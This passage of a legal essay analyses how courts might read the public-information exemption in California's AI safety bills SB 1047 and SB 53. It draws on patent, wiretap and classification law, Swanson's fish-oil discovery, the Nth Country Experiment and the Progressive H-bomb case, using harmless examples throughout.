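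On this reasoning, a chatbot that saves someone months of archival research has provided more than was publicly accessible before. But the Supreme Court was interpreting a privacy exception. An embarrassing record can do harm as soon as a neighbour reads it, whereas a technical paper does harm only if the reader can use it. Arrest records take no expertise to understand, so the case offers no guidance about expertise. The court also weighed privacy against the public's interest in knowing what the government is doing, while SB 53's exemption has no balancing step.

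### How the choice of reader changes the exemption

| Area of law | Assumed reader | What the reader must be able to do | Is the uncatalogued thesis public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | A person interested and ordinarily skilled in the field | Find the document with reasonable diligence and make the invention from it | Probably not |
| Trade secrets | Someone who could profit from the information | Get the information without a substantial investment | Unclear, because it is on a shelf but costly to find |
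| Export controls | Any member of the public, skilled or not | Visit, subscribe or download | Apparently yes |
| Criminal records | Any member of the public | Get the record without searching many scattered offices | No, by analogy |

A specialist can find and understand nearly everything that an ordinary person can, and much more. If an AI law assumes a specialist reader, more information therefore counts as publicly accessible, and the exemption is wider. That makes the law more lenient on the developer, even though a test that mentions expertise can sound stricter. In patent law, the same assumption is stricter on the inventor because more old documents can defeat a patent.

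Suppose a developer's testers collect 100 worrying answers from a new model. Thirty closely match ordinary web pages that anyone could find and follow. Another 45 match papers that only a specialist would find and understand, and 15 match documents on open shelves that nobody could find by subject. The other 10 match nothing published. An ordinary-person test exempts 30 answers and leaves 70 for the developer to assess. A test like the one in patent law exempts 75 and leaves 25. A test that requires only publication, as export control usually does, exempts 90 and leaves 10.

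A developer has some reason to argue for the patent test, because SB 53 uses the phrase "publicly accessible," which patent courts have given a settled meaning over decades. But SB 53 has nothing to do with patents, and it mentions neither a skilled person nor reasonable diligence. In *Lange*, Easterbrook wrote that when a judge has to add words to a statute to make sense of it, it is usually best to ask what the law is for. A judge who asked this about SB 53 would think about the people who might cause a catastrophe with a model's help, some of whom would have no scientific training.

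The developer could answer with Ripple's argument that legislators mean what they write. California's legislature included an ordinary-person test in SB 1047, which it passed in 2024, and left the test out of SB 53 in 2025. That is a fair point, but SB 1047 never became law, so SB 53 did not amend it. The legislators may have wanted SB 53 to assume a more skilled reader, or they may not have considered the question.

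## The ordinary person and the specialist: applying the test

No court ever applied SB 1047's ordinary-person test, because Newsom vetoed the bill. It is still the only version of the exemption that specifies who must be able to access the information. Applying it to particular cases shows how much a judge would have to decide even under a law that specifies this, which SB 53 does not.

Under SB 53, judges will probably make those decisions too. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the exemption. The Office of Emergency Services can make rules about which federal reporting standards a company may follow in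 place of California's, but that power does not cover what counts as public. The state's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack relies on public nuisance law, so it is unlikely to settle the matter.

### Finding the information that mattered

Suppose SB 1047 had become law, and someone then killed a large number of people with a chemical weapon after months of conversations with a covered model. The Attorney General sues the developer, which answers that its model only repeated public information. The judge would have to:

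1. pick out the information from the model that contributed to the attack;
2. decide who the ordinary person is;
3. decide what tools, money and time that person has;
4. decide how much difficulty the word "reasonably" allows;
5. weigh the evidence on whether such a person could have got the information, and rule against whichever side has the burden of proof if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The first step might remove most of the transcript, leaving perhaps 12 of 400 answers that made any difference to the attack. If 11 of those were on ordinary web pages and the twelfth was not, the exemption would still not cover the twelfth. The developer could still argue that the twelfth answer by itself contributed too little to meet the bill's separate requirement that it "materially enabled" the harm.

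A judge should start from the attacker's question, because almost any answer is easy to find once you know it. Someone who asks a chatbot how to stop a statue crumbling in sea air may learn that conservators call the problem "salt crystallisation" and treat it with a "consolidant". If the developer's lawyer searches for those terms in court, useful pages will come up in seconds, but a person who didn't know the terms might have found only advertisements for patio sealant.

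Whether information counts as publicly accessible can also depend on the date. A journal might charge for a paper when the model explains it and make it free before the trial. The bill did not specify a date, but the sensible one is the day the attacker got the answer, since the exclusion is based on the assumption that the attacker could have gotten it elsewhere.

Developers would have had to make a similar judgement before release, with no attack to look back on. The California Legislature's bill would have required them to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Those records would have shown what a model could do, but the bill did not require a matching test of what people could find without the model.

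### Three candidates

SB 1047 did not define "ordinary person". One possible definition comes from negligence law, where courts compare a defendant's conduct with that of a reasonably careful person. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill cited California's negligence statute, which refers to "ordinary care", and the bill's main duty was to take reasonable care. But courts developed the negligence standard to measure caution, such as whether someone mops up a spill or keeps a ladder away from power lines, rather than how well people look things up. If a judge used it to measure how well people look things up, the exemption might cover little beyond common knowledge.

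Another candidate is the average adult with internet access, who can use a search engine, open several results and watch a video, but who gives up on pages with equations. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which defends the bill against several common criticisms, seems to use this standard when it explains that the bill covers only marginal risks, "not bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable".

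A motivated non-specialist also has no scientific training but badly wants the answer. This person buys textbooks, pays for papers, asks questions on forums and keeps going for weeks. That is a better description of someone planning an attack, since hardly anyone would attempt mass murder based on twenty minutes of searching. But it is hard to decide how much effort the test should assume. After a year of evening study, this person knows a fair amount of chemistry, and the test starts to exempt whatever a specialist could get, which Calvin said the August amendment ruled out.

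A developer would argue that the ordinary person is a motivated non-specialist, because a more capable reader widens the exemption. The Attorney General would argue for someone closer to the cautious pedestrian. The average adult with internet access fits the wording best, but the developer would have a decent argument from the exemption's purpose. The exemption makes sense because some attackers would have got the information anyway, and those attackers don't give up easily.

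### What people know and what they can look up

After the August amendments, a critic of the bill argued in an online discussion that its supporters were misdescribing it when they kept saying that developers would not be liable for public information. Under the text, developers might be liable if an ordinary person could not reasonably have obtained that information. The critic thought the standard unclear and pointed out that the ordinary person of tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) seems to know very little. Many facts that any programmer considers elementary might be beyond such a person, and a company could then be liable for a model that explained them.

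On one reading, the exemption depends on what people can access, whether or not they already know it. Few people know the melting point of beeswax, but nearly everyone could find it in a minute. Most basic technical facts would therefore be exempt.

A federal court had drawn the same distinction in a dispute about Wi-Fi. The Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting electronic communications but makes an exception for those sent over a system that leaves them "readily accessible to the general public". Chief Judge James Holderman (2012) had to decide in *In re Innovatio IP Ventures, LLC Patent Litigation* whether the exception covered unencrypted networks in places such as hotels and coffee shops, where a patent owner wanted to collect data as evidence of infringement. A basic device for capturing the traffic cost $198, and the software to read it was free. Holderman accepted that most people did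 not know how easily a stranger could do this, but he held that their ignorance was irrelevant because the exception does not depend on what the public knows to be accessible. He also remarked that the answer might have been different five or ten years earlier, when the equipment might have been harder to get.

A year later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, read the same phrase the other way. Google's Street View cars had picked up emails and passwords from home networks as they drove past. In *Joffe v. Google, Inc.* (2013), the court held that this traffic was not readily accessible, partly because Wi-Fi signals don't travel far and "most of the general public lacks the expertise" to intercept and decode it. Google argued that anyone could buy the hardware and download the software. The court answered that anyone can also buy a device that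 secretly logs keystrokes, and that this doesn't make every keystroke public.

That passage is no longer the law. According to EPIC's *Ben Joffe v. Google*, Google asked for a rehearing, and in December 2013 the court issued an amended opinion that decided only that Wi-Fi data is not a "radio communication" under the act. EPIC, a privacy organisation, had filed a brief in the case. The original opinion is still a useful example of how judges might reason about SB 1047's phrase.

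The reply therefore answers the critic's example but does not resolve the complaint about clarity. Two federal courts considered the same cheap equipment and disagreed about whether the skill to use it mattered. SB 1047 would have invited the same disagreement about papers that anyone can download but few can understand. One defender of the bill conceded part of this in the online discussion, saying that a developer could not count on the exclusion if jargon would have kept an ordinary person from finding weapons information and the model got them past it. A court would then have to ask whether the harm would have happened without the model.

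The uncertainty would usually have been manageable for a company, because misjudging the exclusion did not automatically make a developer liable. A court would still have asked whether the developer took reasonable care. The factors listed in the bill included the quality of the company's safety protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, how that protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. A cautious developer could have treated doubtful answers as covered by the bill and added safeguards, though this would sometimes have blocked answers that were exempt.

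### Means, time and "reasonably"

The ordinary person could use any source except a covered model or a derivative of one. That includes libraries, forums, videos and paid databases. It also includes smaller AI models, which complicate the comparison.

"Reasonably" excludes information that is accessible only in theory, but the bill didn't specify how much money or time a person could be expected to spend. A $40 journal article surely qualifies. A $150,000 aerial survey, which the Indiana court in the *Amoco* case treated as a substantial investment, surely doesn't, and neither does an uncatalogued thesis that someone would have to fly to Portugal to look for. Most real disputes would fall between these extremes.

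A judge would also have to decide which purpose to measure the effort against. Two weeks of reading is an unreasonable amount of effort for fixing a garden statue, but a small amount for someone who wants to kill hundreds of people. The bill attached "reasonably" to the ordinary person, which suggests ordinary purposes and a fairly short search. A developer would reply that nobody causes a critical harm while pursuing an ordinary purpose, so a short search is the wrong comparison. The wording seems to slightly favour the short search.

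Downloading a file takes no special skill, so Calvin's remark about people with highly specialised skills makes sense only if "accessible" also includes finding the right document, understanding it, or both. His virology example involves both. He does not address the case of a famous paper that is easy to find but too difficult for most people to understand.

### Who has to prove it

In an ordinary civil case, the side with the burden of proof must show that its version of a disputed fact is more likely true than not. SB 1047 did not say who had the burden on the public-information exemption, and a developer and the Attorney General could each have made a reasonable argument that the other side had it.

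The Attorney General would have relied on the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Simpson Strong-Tie Co. v. Gore* (2010). A lawyer had placed newspaper advertisements looking for people whose wooden decks contained galvanised screws from Simpson and two other companies, and Simpson sued him for defamation. California lets defendants get some lawsuits over speech dismissed early, but exempts lawsuits over certain commercial statements. Simpson argued that its lawsuit was exempt and that the lawyer had to prove otherwise. The court disagreed, citing a long-standing rule that whoever claims an exception to a general statute must prove that it applies. It said that departing from this rule requires a compelling reason.

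A developer would have pointed to section 500 of the state's Evidence Code, under which each party must prove every fact essential to its own claim. The Attorney General's claim would have required a critical harm, and the definition of critical harm excluded harm from accessible information. The developer would have argued that the state therefore had to prove the information was not accessible. Simpson had also invoked section 500, without success, but the exemption in that case was in a separate section of the code, while SB 1047's was inside the definition.

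Some California statutes state expressly who must prove an exemption. The securities law, reproduced in Justia's *California Corporations Code Section 25163* (2011), puts the burden of proving "an exemption or an exception from a definition" on the person claiming it. FindLaw's *California Code, Financial Code* (2025) contains the same sentence in another statute. A health law, in Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 112260*, adds that the state need not disprove an exemption in its pleadings or at trial. SB 1047 had no such clause. The developer could argue that legislators know how to put this burden on a company and chose not to, while the Attorney General could respond that these clauses only restate the general rule.

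The Attorney General has the stronger argument, for a practical reason as well as the precedent. A developer can show that information is accessible by producing one suitable page and evidence that an ordinary person could have reached it, whereas the state would have to rule out every website, library and forum to show that it isn't.

The same dispute could arise under SB 53, which gives developers an extra protection. The law does not punish a misleading statement about catastrophic risk if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that made a serious attempt to check whether some information was public, and wrongly concluded that it was, might therefore escape a penalty for saying so publicly.

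### Two hundred searchers

The most direct evidence would come from giving ordinary people the question and seeing how well they answer it. Litigants already commission research on the public. Before suing, Simpson paid a firm to survey 214 shoppers at nine home improvement stores, and reported that the advertisement made them less likely to buy its screws. Researchers have also run trials in which one group uses only the internet, but to measure uplift, not to apply a legal definition.

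Suppose a developer recruits 200 adults with no scientific training (all numbers here are invented). Each gets a laptop, $50 for paywalls and three hours to answer the attacker's question without a covered model. Sixty of them, or 30 percent, find a source that contains the answer. Only 22 of the 200, or 11 percent, understand the source well enough to state the answer correctly.

| Success rate the court demands | If finding the source is enough (30% succeed) | If the searcher must state the answer (11% succeed) |
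|---|---|---|
| 10% | Accessible | Accessible |
| 25% | Accessible | Not accessible |
| 50% | Not accessible | Not accessible |

The bill did not specify a rate. If "an ordinary person" means a typical one, 50 percent is the natural choice, and the developer loses on either measure. At a rate of 10 percent, nine in ten untrained people would still have needed the model to get the information, though a developer might argue that information is within the public's reach if one in ten can get it in an afternoon.

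The time limit could matter just as much. If the searchers had three days, perhaps 110 of the 200 (55 percent) would find the source, enough for all three thresholds in the first column. The choice of volunteers matters too. People who answer an advertisement on a university noticeboard probably search better than people recruited outside a supermarket, so each side would recruit the group more likely to produce the result it wants.

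The burden of proof could then decide the case. Suppose the state runs its own trial of the same size, and only 40 people, or 20 percent, find the source. If the judge requires at least 25 percent and considers the two trials equally credible, the evidence is evenly balanced, and the side that had to prove the point loses.

These trials measure what ordinary people can do, but the attacker may be a specialist. A trained chemist might use a chatbot to save an hour reading a paper that no one in the trial could understand. The exemption would not protect the developer in that case, because an ordinary person could not have got the information. But the developer could argue that its model had not materially enabled the attack, since the chemist could have read the paper instead. The *Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway.

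### Three answers under two laws

The dangerous details of a weapons case are better left out, so the examples here are three harmless answers, each treated as if it had been the crucial piece of information in a mass-casualty attack. The first is the melting point of beeswax, which is on many web pages. The second is a plain-language explanation of a free but highly mathematical paper on how salt moves through limestone. The third is advice on treating a particular statue, of the sort a hired conservator would give after looking at photographs.

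| Answer | SB 1047, careful person of negligence law | SB 1047, average adult online | SB 1047, motivated non-specialist | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page found by a simple search | Exempt if the person may look things up | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Specialist paper in plain language | Not exempt | Probably not exempt | Possibly exempt | Unclear |
| Advice a consultant would give | Not exempt | Probably not exempt | Probably not exempt | Probably not exempt |

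The beeswax answer is an easy case. Any adult can find the figure, and a model that states it gives the reader the same information in almost the same form. The case would be difficult under SB 1047 only if we assumed that the ordinary person never looks anything up, and the word "accessible" weighs against that assumption.

For the limestone paper, SB 1047's result depends on whether access includes understanding. An average adult could download the paper in a minute and understand none of it. If downloading is enough, the model's explanation is exempt, as it would have been under the June 2024 wording. If the adult has to understand the paper, the explanation isn't exempt unless someone has published a readable summary. A motivated non-specialist might work through the mathematics in a few weeks with a textbook, and the result would then depend on whether a few weeks is reasonable.

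Because the paper is public, SB 53 requires the developer to show only that the model's explanation is substantially similar to it. The developer would compare the explanation to a translation, which presents the same findings in different words. The state would answer that the exemption refers to *form*, and that turning equations into plain English changes the form drastically. Both arguments are plausible. The developer's chances are better than under SB 1047, because SB 53's exemption does not require it to show that an untrained reader could have used the original.

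There is no document to compare the consultant's advice with. But both laws refer to "sources" without limiting them to writing, so a developer could argue that a consultant who takes any paying client is a publicly accessible source. This argument is barely plausible for a statue, where an ordinary person can find a conservator and pay a few hundred dollars, although the advice does not exist until the conservator gives it. It is much less convincing for a weapon, since a reputable expert would refuse, and a source that refuses is not reasonably accessible. Whether the attacker could have hired an unscrupulous expert is more relevant to whether the model materially enabled the harm, because the attacker might not have needed the model if such experts were cheap and easy to find.

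Under SB 53 the developer faces a further obstacle, because the weapons category concerns "expert-level assistance". If information counted as public whenever a hired expert could supply it, the exemption would remove most of what that phrase covers. Courts usually avoid reading an exception so broadly that it defeats the rule, and in *Simpson* the Supreme Court of California said that the exemption at issue "should be narrowly construed". A California judge would therefore probably not accept a hired expert as a public source, even though foundation models are the only source SB 53 excludes by name.

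## When assembled information differs from its sources

Nearly every fact in a conservator's advice about a statue may be in print, even though the advice itself is not. Whether SB 53 exempts a chatbot's version of that advice depends partly on what the model did to produce it. A model can do four things with public material:

- retrieve it, which means passing on what a source states, like the melting point of beeswax;
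- explain it, which means putting a source into words the reader understands;
- assemble it, which means choosing pieces from several sources and arranging them for a purpose, so that only the choice and the arrangement are new;
- infer something from it, which means stating a conclusion that no source contains.

Assembling and inferring are both kinds of synthesis. They often happen together, but either can happen alone. For example, someone can compile a good reading list without inferring anything, or notice what a single published photograph implies without assembling anything.

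### Fish oil and cold fingers

People with Raynaud's syndrome lose blood flow to their fingers when they get cold. By the mid-1980s, one group of medical papers had shown that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and another had reported that some people with Raynaud's have unusually viscous blood. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, read both groups and proposed in 1986 that fish oil might help these patients. He had found no earlier publication that suggested it.

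*Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 central articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's syndrome. A reader following the references in either group would not have reached the other.

Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) describe the general pattern in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. If one literature shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C, anyone who reads both can suspect that A affects C. But if the two literatures never cite each other, and no other article cites them together, quite possibly nobody has read both. Scientists cope with the growth of science by specialising, and the number of possible connections between papers grows much faster than the number of papers. The medical database that Swanson and Smalheiser searched had 8 million records, which form about 32 trillion pairs, nearly all of them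 worthless.

Researchers at Albany Medical College soon tested fish oil on 32 patients, with olive oil as the placebo, and reported the results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). In the fish-oil group, the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31 minutes to 47 after six weeks. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, cold stopped causing attacks in five of the 11 who took fish oil and one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came with another disease did not benefit.

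Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, took an early report of this trial as support for his method. The trial was small, and the Albany researchers may have had the idea on their own. Swanson and Smalheiser accepted that they could check only published work, not private thoughts. Still, the trial is good evidence that public papers can together imply a conclusion that none of them states and that is at least partly right.

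An undrawn conclusion is only one kind of undiscovered public knowledge. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, also lists the hidden refutation, where a published result undermines a hypothesis and nobody has noticed. Swanson and Smalheiser found a similar case in indomethacin, a drug that seemed to protect against Alzheimer's disease. Indirect evidence in the literature suggested it might also worsen some patients' thinking, and they alerted neuroscientists. A hidden refutation could also help someone planning harm, because learning that a published method fails saves the time of trying it.

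### Why assembly might add danger

Swanson's reasoning works as well for harm as for medicine. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, a review of his legacy, mentions that he also used the approach on viruses as weapons. Assembling public facts adds danger if choosing the relevant ones takes expertise and the chosen set lets someone do what no single fact would. In that case, a model that does the choosing can give a novice something dangerous that the public record did not offer in usable form.

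The premise that each fact is public is true of most statements a model makes, but not always of the way it combines them. Suppose that restoring a statue involves 12 decisions and that the literature recommends three options for each, only one of which works. There are 3^12, or 531,441, possible plans. Every step of every plan is in print, but nobody has published which plan is correct. A model that identifies it therefore supplies information that was not public, so the premise is slightly false and the argument as a whole is stronger. The number of plans overstates the difficulty, though. If each failure shows which choice was wrong, the restorer will fail at most 24 times.

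The evidence on expertise is mixed. Swanson and Smalheiser thought that recognising a meaningful connection took "a high level of subject expertise", and they designed their software to help a human searcher rather than replace one. But Swanson had no medical training. He was persistent, good at searching, and able to follow a medical paper.

Simple programs have been poor at picking out the important connections. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that listed possible connections to Raynaud's and ranked them by how many related concepts they shared. Fish oil, the right answer, ranked 1,025th on this measure and 1,512th on a second. Gordon and Lindsay (1996) replicated the fish-oil discovery with computer-based searches, but they already knew what they were looking for. These programs counted words and shared terms. A current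 language model can follow the argument of a paper, so their failures are weak evidence of what it could do.

The 59 articles Swanson assembled justified a clinical trial but did not themselves cure anyone, and the trial still needed doctors, patients, equipment and 17 weeks. Assembling them seems to have given the field a better place to start, which is a real contribution but a smaller one than the premise suggests.

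### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the US government tested how far public sources could take people toward designing a nuclear weapon. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates and no access to nuclear secrets to produce a credible design from the open literature. Officials were worried about the "Nth country", the next state to get the bomb, and wanted to know how hard it would be.

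The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, describes how the laboratory ran the project. David Dobson worked on it throughout. David Pipkorn left for another job at the laboratory, and Robert Selden joined. They could use the laboratory's computers, but the committee supervising them communicated only in writing so that nobody could reveal an answer through a facial expression. They had a design after about three person-years of work. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, later told Dobson that it would have exploded.

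The experiment largely supports the premise about public facts, but the physicists reported possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in print, and government reviewers have kept the details secret. The physicists also had a large advantage over the scientists of the 1940s because they knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

It supports the premise about expertise more strongly. Officials at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, and Frank suggested they could not. These three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and the laboratory had picked them for their ability to do independent research. The laboratory never tried a weaker team, so we can't conclude that one would have failed.

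The result was a design on paper. The project's cost estimates included a $60 million plant to make the nuclear material and a staff of several hundred. Frank also argued that technical people would find it much harder to pass on understanding than to pass on documents. He was referring partly to tacit knowledge, which cannot be gained by assembling printed sources.

The government then classified nearly everything about the experiment, except that the physicists had used only unclassified sources and had succeeded. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, reports that when officials released part of the final report in 1995, they withheld the entire bibliography, even though every publication on it was unclassified. A bibliography contains no physics, so the reviewers apparently thought the selection itself was valuable, though they may just have been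 cautious. The National Security Archive thinks they were probably too cautious with another document from the experiment.

An AI developer could run into the same difficulty. To show that a model's answer is public, the developer would have to cite the sources, and a list of sources for a dangerous answer might be more useful to an attacker than the answer itself. SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect public safety. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as safety permits, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

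### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 a federal judge had to decide whether the government could stop a magazine from publishing assembled information of this kind. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive* about how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical accuracy. The department asked the magazine not to publish it, and then sued.

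Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The government replied that some of the article was not public, and that it could censor even public information if, "when drawn together, synthesized and collated", the information threatened immediate and irreparable harm. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He accepted that parts of the article had appeared in "scattered public sources", but found the whole more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything in print.

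Warren gave weight to the skill that Morland's writing had required. Morland had to separate relevant from irrelevant information, and either ask the right questions or guess well. Warren compared him with the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Millions of people had seen the photograph, but hardly any of them could have worked out the explosion's power from it.

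Warren was more modest than the government about what the article would enable. He thought it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a country needs a large industry and many scientists to build a hydrogen bomb. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one faster by avoiding "blind alleys". He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked an elementary point in their equations, and that no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

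The defendants went back to court in June with newspaper, magazine and encyclopedia articles that they said revealed the same secret. They also cited two government reports that had been available in the public section of the Los Alamos library for several years, after somebody declassified them by mistake. Warren refused to lift the injunction. He found that the articles contained only speculation about the main ideas, often vague, and were "clearly dissimilar" from Morland's account. In his view, the reports had never legally entered the public domain, because their release was an error and the library removed them once officials noticed it.

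Warren's reasoning is the closest an American court has come to the question in SB 53, but it is not a direct precedent for synthesis. He believed that at least one important concept in the article was missing from the public literature, so he never had to decide a case in which every piece was public. According to a statement reprinted in Opinion Archives' *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic secret took up just eleven lines of the manuscript. If that is right, most of the danger came from one insight, and the comprehensive treatment that impressed Warren mattered less. Another statement in the same account suggested that many competent scientists could have reached the same result from public documents and ordinary reasoning.

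Events soon supported that suggestion. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn to identify published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, later explained the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper also published. The government dropped its case, and the appeals court vacated the injunction without endorsing Warren's reasoning. *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

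The ending counts against the view that assembly is always a high barrier, since several people outside the weapons programme did it within months. They had advantages, though, because the Argonne physicists were specialists and everyone knew from the lawsuit that Morland had found something.

### Classifying a compilation

Under the executive branch's general rule, set out in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standards for secrecy and that the individual items do not already reveal.

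Suppose an army base publishes a bus timetable, a menu and a calendar of school holidays for soldiers' children. None of them is sensitive, but if all three change in the same week of March, someone who compares them might work out when a unit is leaving. The rule would let officials classify a document that combines the three, but not a plain list of the base's bus stops, however long, because a longer list reveals no new relationship.

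Swanson's fish-oil argument would meet the part of the test about new relationships, since the connection appeared in neither literature, but a plain-language explanation of one paper usually would not. The rule therefore separates assembly and inference from retrieval and explanation better than anything in SB 53.

The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials cannot use it to classify a private citizen's notes from a public library or a chatbot's summary of published papers. The Atomic Energy Act, which the government used against *The Progressive*, also covers private work, but only on nuclear subjects. In a brief in that case, the Federation of American Scientists warned that recombinant DNA might someday raise the same conflict.

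SB 53 does not censor anyone, so its drafters could have borrowed the compilation rule without the constitutional problem that Warren faced, but they did not mention compilations. A developer could argue that this omission settles the matter, because the idea had been in federal rules for years and legislators could easily have included it. The state would answer that the phrase "substantially similar form" already has the same effect as a compilation rule.

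### What "substantially similar form" compares

Before deciding whether a model's output is similar to something public, a judge has to choose how much of the output to compare, such as a sentence, an answer or a whole conversation.

A developer would prefer to compare a model's output with public sources one sentence at a time, since "information" often means facts, and people usually state facts in single sentences. But nearly every factual sentence a model produces has a close match somewhere, so the words "in a substantially similar form" would hardly ever make a difference. Judges try to avoid reading a statute in a way that leaves some of its words without effect.

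The state might prefer to compare whole conversations with public documents, which would catch a model that gives dangerous help in small steps. But the exemption would then almost never apply, because even a conversation made up of 400 encyclopedia quotations wouldn't match any single document.

Comparing answers avoids both problems, and it is close to what Warren did when he compared Morland's entire article with the other published ones. But the length of an answer is arbitrary. The same advice might come in one long reply or twelve short ones, and the law should not treat these differently.

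The statute refers to "a source", in the singular. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote of "a publicly available source" when it summarised the exemption, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) uses "another source". This suggests that one source must contain all the information, but the evidence is weak because courts ordinarily read a singular noun as including the plural. Even if several sources can count together, though, twelve papers in twelve journals do not have a similar *form* to one finished plan.

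A better argument relies on the word "from". SB 53 excludes a risk "from" information that is public in a similar form. If separate facts are harmless until somebody combines them, the risk comes from the combination, and the exemption would apply only if the combination is public too. On this reading, a judge would compare whatever part of the output creates the risk with public sources. That part might be a single sentence, as with Morland's eleven lines, or several replies. This seems the most sensible interpretation, though a developer could fairly complain that it is hard to apply before release, when the company has to guess which part of an answer would matter.

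The judge would also have to ask who assembled the information. Suppose a user asks a chatbot twelve narrow questions about limestone, and a different paper answers each one. If the user already knew which questions to ask, the user assembled the plan and the model only retrieved the pieces. If the user instead asked "what should I find out next?" after each reply, the model chose the questions. The model's twelve factual replies could be identical in both conversations. Warren's remark that the right questions had to be asked applies here, and a transcript would usually show who chose them.

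### A conclusion from a dozen papers

Suppose a model reads 12 papers on salt damage and writes a 13-sentence answer. Each of the first 12 sentences reports a finding from one paper. The last sentence recommends a particular coating, which none of the papers recommends. As before, this harmless advice stands in for help with a weapon.

| What the judge compares | The twelve findings | The recommendation | What the developer still has to assess |
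|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence | Exempt | Not exempt | The recommendation alone |
| The answer | Not exempt | Not exempt | All 13 sentences |
| The conversation | Not exempt | Not exempt | All 13 sentences and everything around them |

If the judge compares individual sentences, the developer has to defend only the final recommendation, and can argue that a recommendation without reasons is not expert-level help. The developer could also train the model to stop after the twelfth sentence. The whole answer would then be exempt, although most readers could supply the ending. Anyone who has just read that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and that Raynaud's patients have unusually viscous blood, can guess that fish oil might help them. Swanson's difficult step was putting those two facts together, which a sentence-by-sentence test would exempt while covering only the easy conclusion.

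If the judge compares whole answers, the judge considers the recommendation and its supporting findings together, and the exemption covers them only if somebody has published a similar combination. A review article might qualify, as might a textbook chapter that discusses the same findings and recommends the same coating, even in different words and a different order.

The public record sometimes contains the right answer among many wrong ones. If an online forum has fifty suggested treatments and a model repeats the one that works, the text matches a public source almost exactly. But the model's answer also indicates which suggestion to trust, and the forum did not. Warren thought this mattered, since he dismissed articles that only speculated about the design. SB 53 is less clear, because "form" seems to refer to how the information appears, not how reliable it is. A developer would have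 a good argument that the answer is exempt. That argument would be weaker if the model had added that the other 49 suggestions fail, because that statement would need its own public match.

Publication can also change whether the exemption applies. A model that proposed fish oil for Raynaud's would have matched no public source before Swanson's article appeared in 1986, but would have matched one afterward. Suppose instead that a chatbot had proposed it first and a user had posted the answer on a blog. The developer would call the blog the source, while the state would say the source was the chatbot, since SB 53 does not count foundation models as public sources. The state's reading is better, because otherwise anybody could make an answer exempt by pasting it into a web page.

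### Making room for "expert-level assistance"

Experts know some things that nobody has published, but most of what they offer a client is judgement about published material. An exemption that covered such judgement would therefore conflict with the phrase "expert-level assistance" in SB 53's weapons category, as would one that counted hired experts as public sources.

The Assembly committee also seems to have associated expertise with published material. Discussing biological weapons in September 2025, it wrote that language models had spread research by "synthesizing expertise from different fields" and presenting it accessibly, and that people could use the same ability for harm.

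A broad exemption would still leave "expert-level assistance" some meaning, but not much. Someone might send a chatbot a photograph of a statue whose coating has turned white after a week and ask what went wrong. A developer could fairly argue that the diagnosis falls outside the exemption because no public source discusses that statue. But most sentences in the diagnosis would be general statements about coatings and damp, and a judge who compared sentences would find nearly all of them in print.

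The two phrases fit together much better if the judge compares the part of the output that creates the risk:

| What the model does | Is it expert-level assistance? | Is it public in a similar form? | Can the risk count as catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a specialist manual that is freely available | Possibly | Yes | No |
| Explains a specialist paper in plain language | Sometimes | Unclear | Unclear |
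| Assembles a plan that takes training to choose | Yes | No, unless someone has published a similar plan | Yes |
| Collects ten easy tips from ten websites | No | Probably not | No |
| Infers a useful conclusion that only a specialist would draw | Yes | No | Yes |

Under this interpretation, each phrase excludes material that the other would not. The exemption excludes the specialist manual because it was already available to everyone, even though it may be very sophisticated. The ten tips may be a new combination, but choosing them took no skill, so they do not meet the requirement of expert-level assistance. Most rearrangement of existing text is not expert work, so developers would not have to treat every instance as a possible catastrophe. They would have to assess answers that a person would otherwise have needed a specialist to provide, and that no specialist has already written down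 in a similar form.

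## Why biosecurity experts worry about scattered papers

Calvin's example of a harm that SB 1047 should cover was an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers. The worry behind it has five steps:

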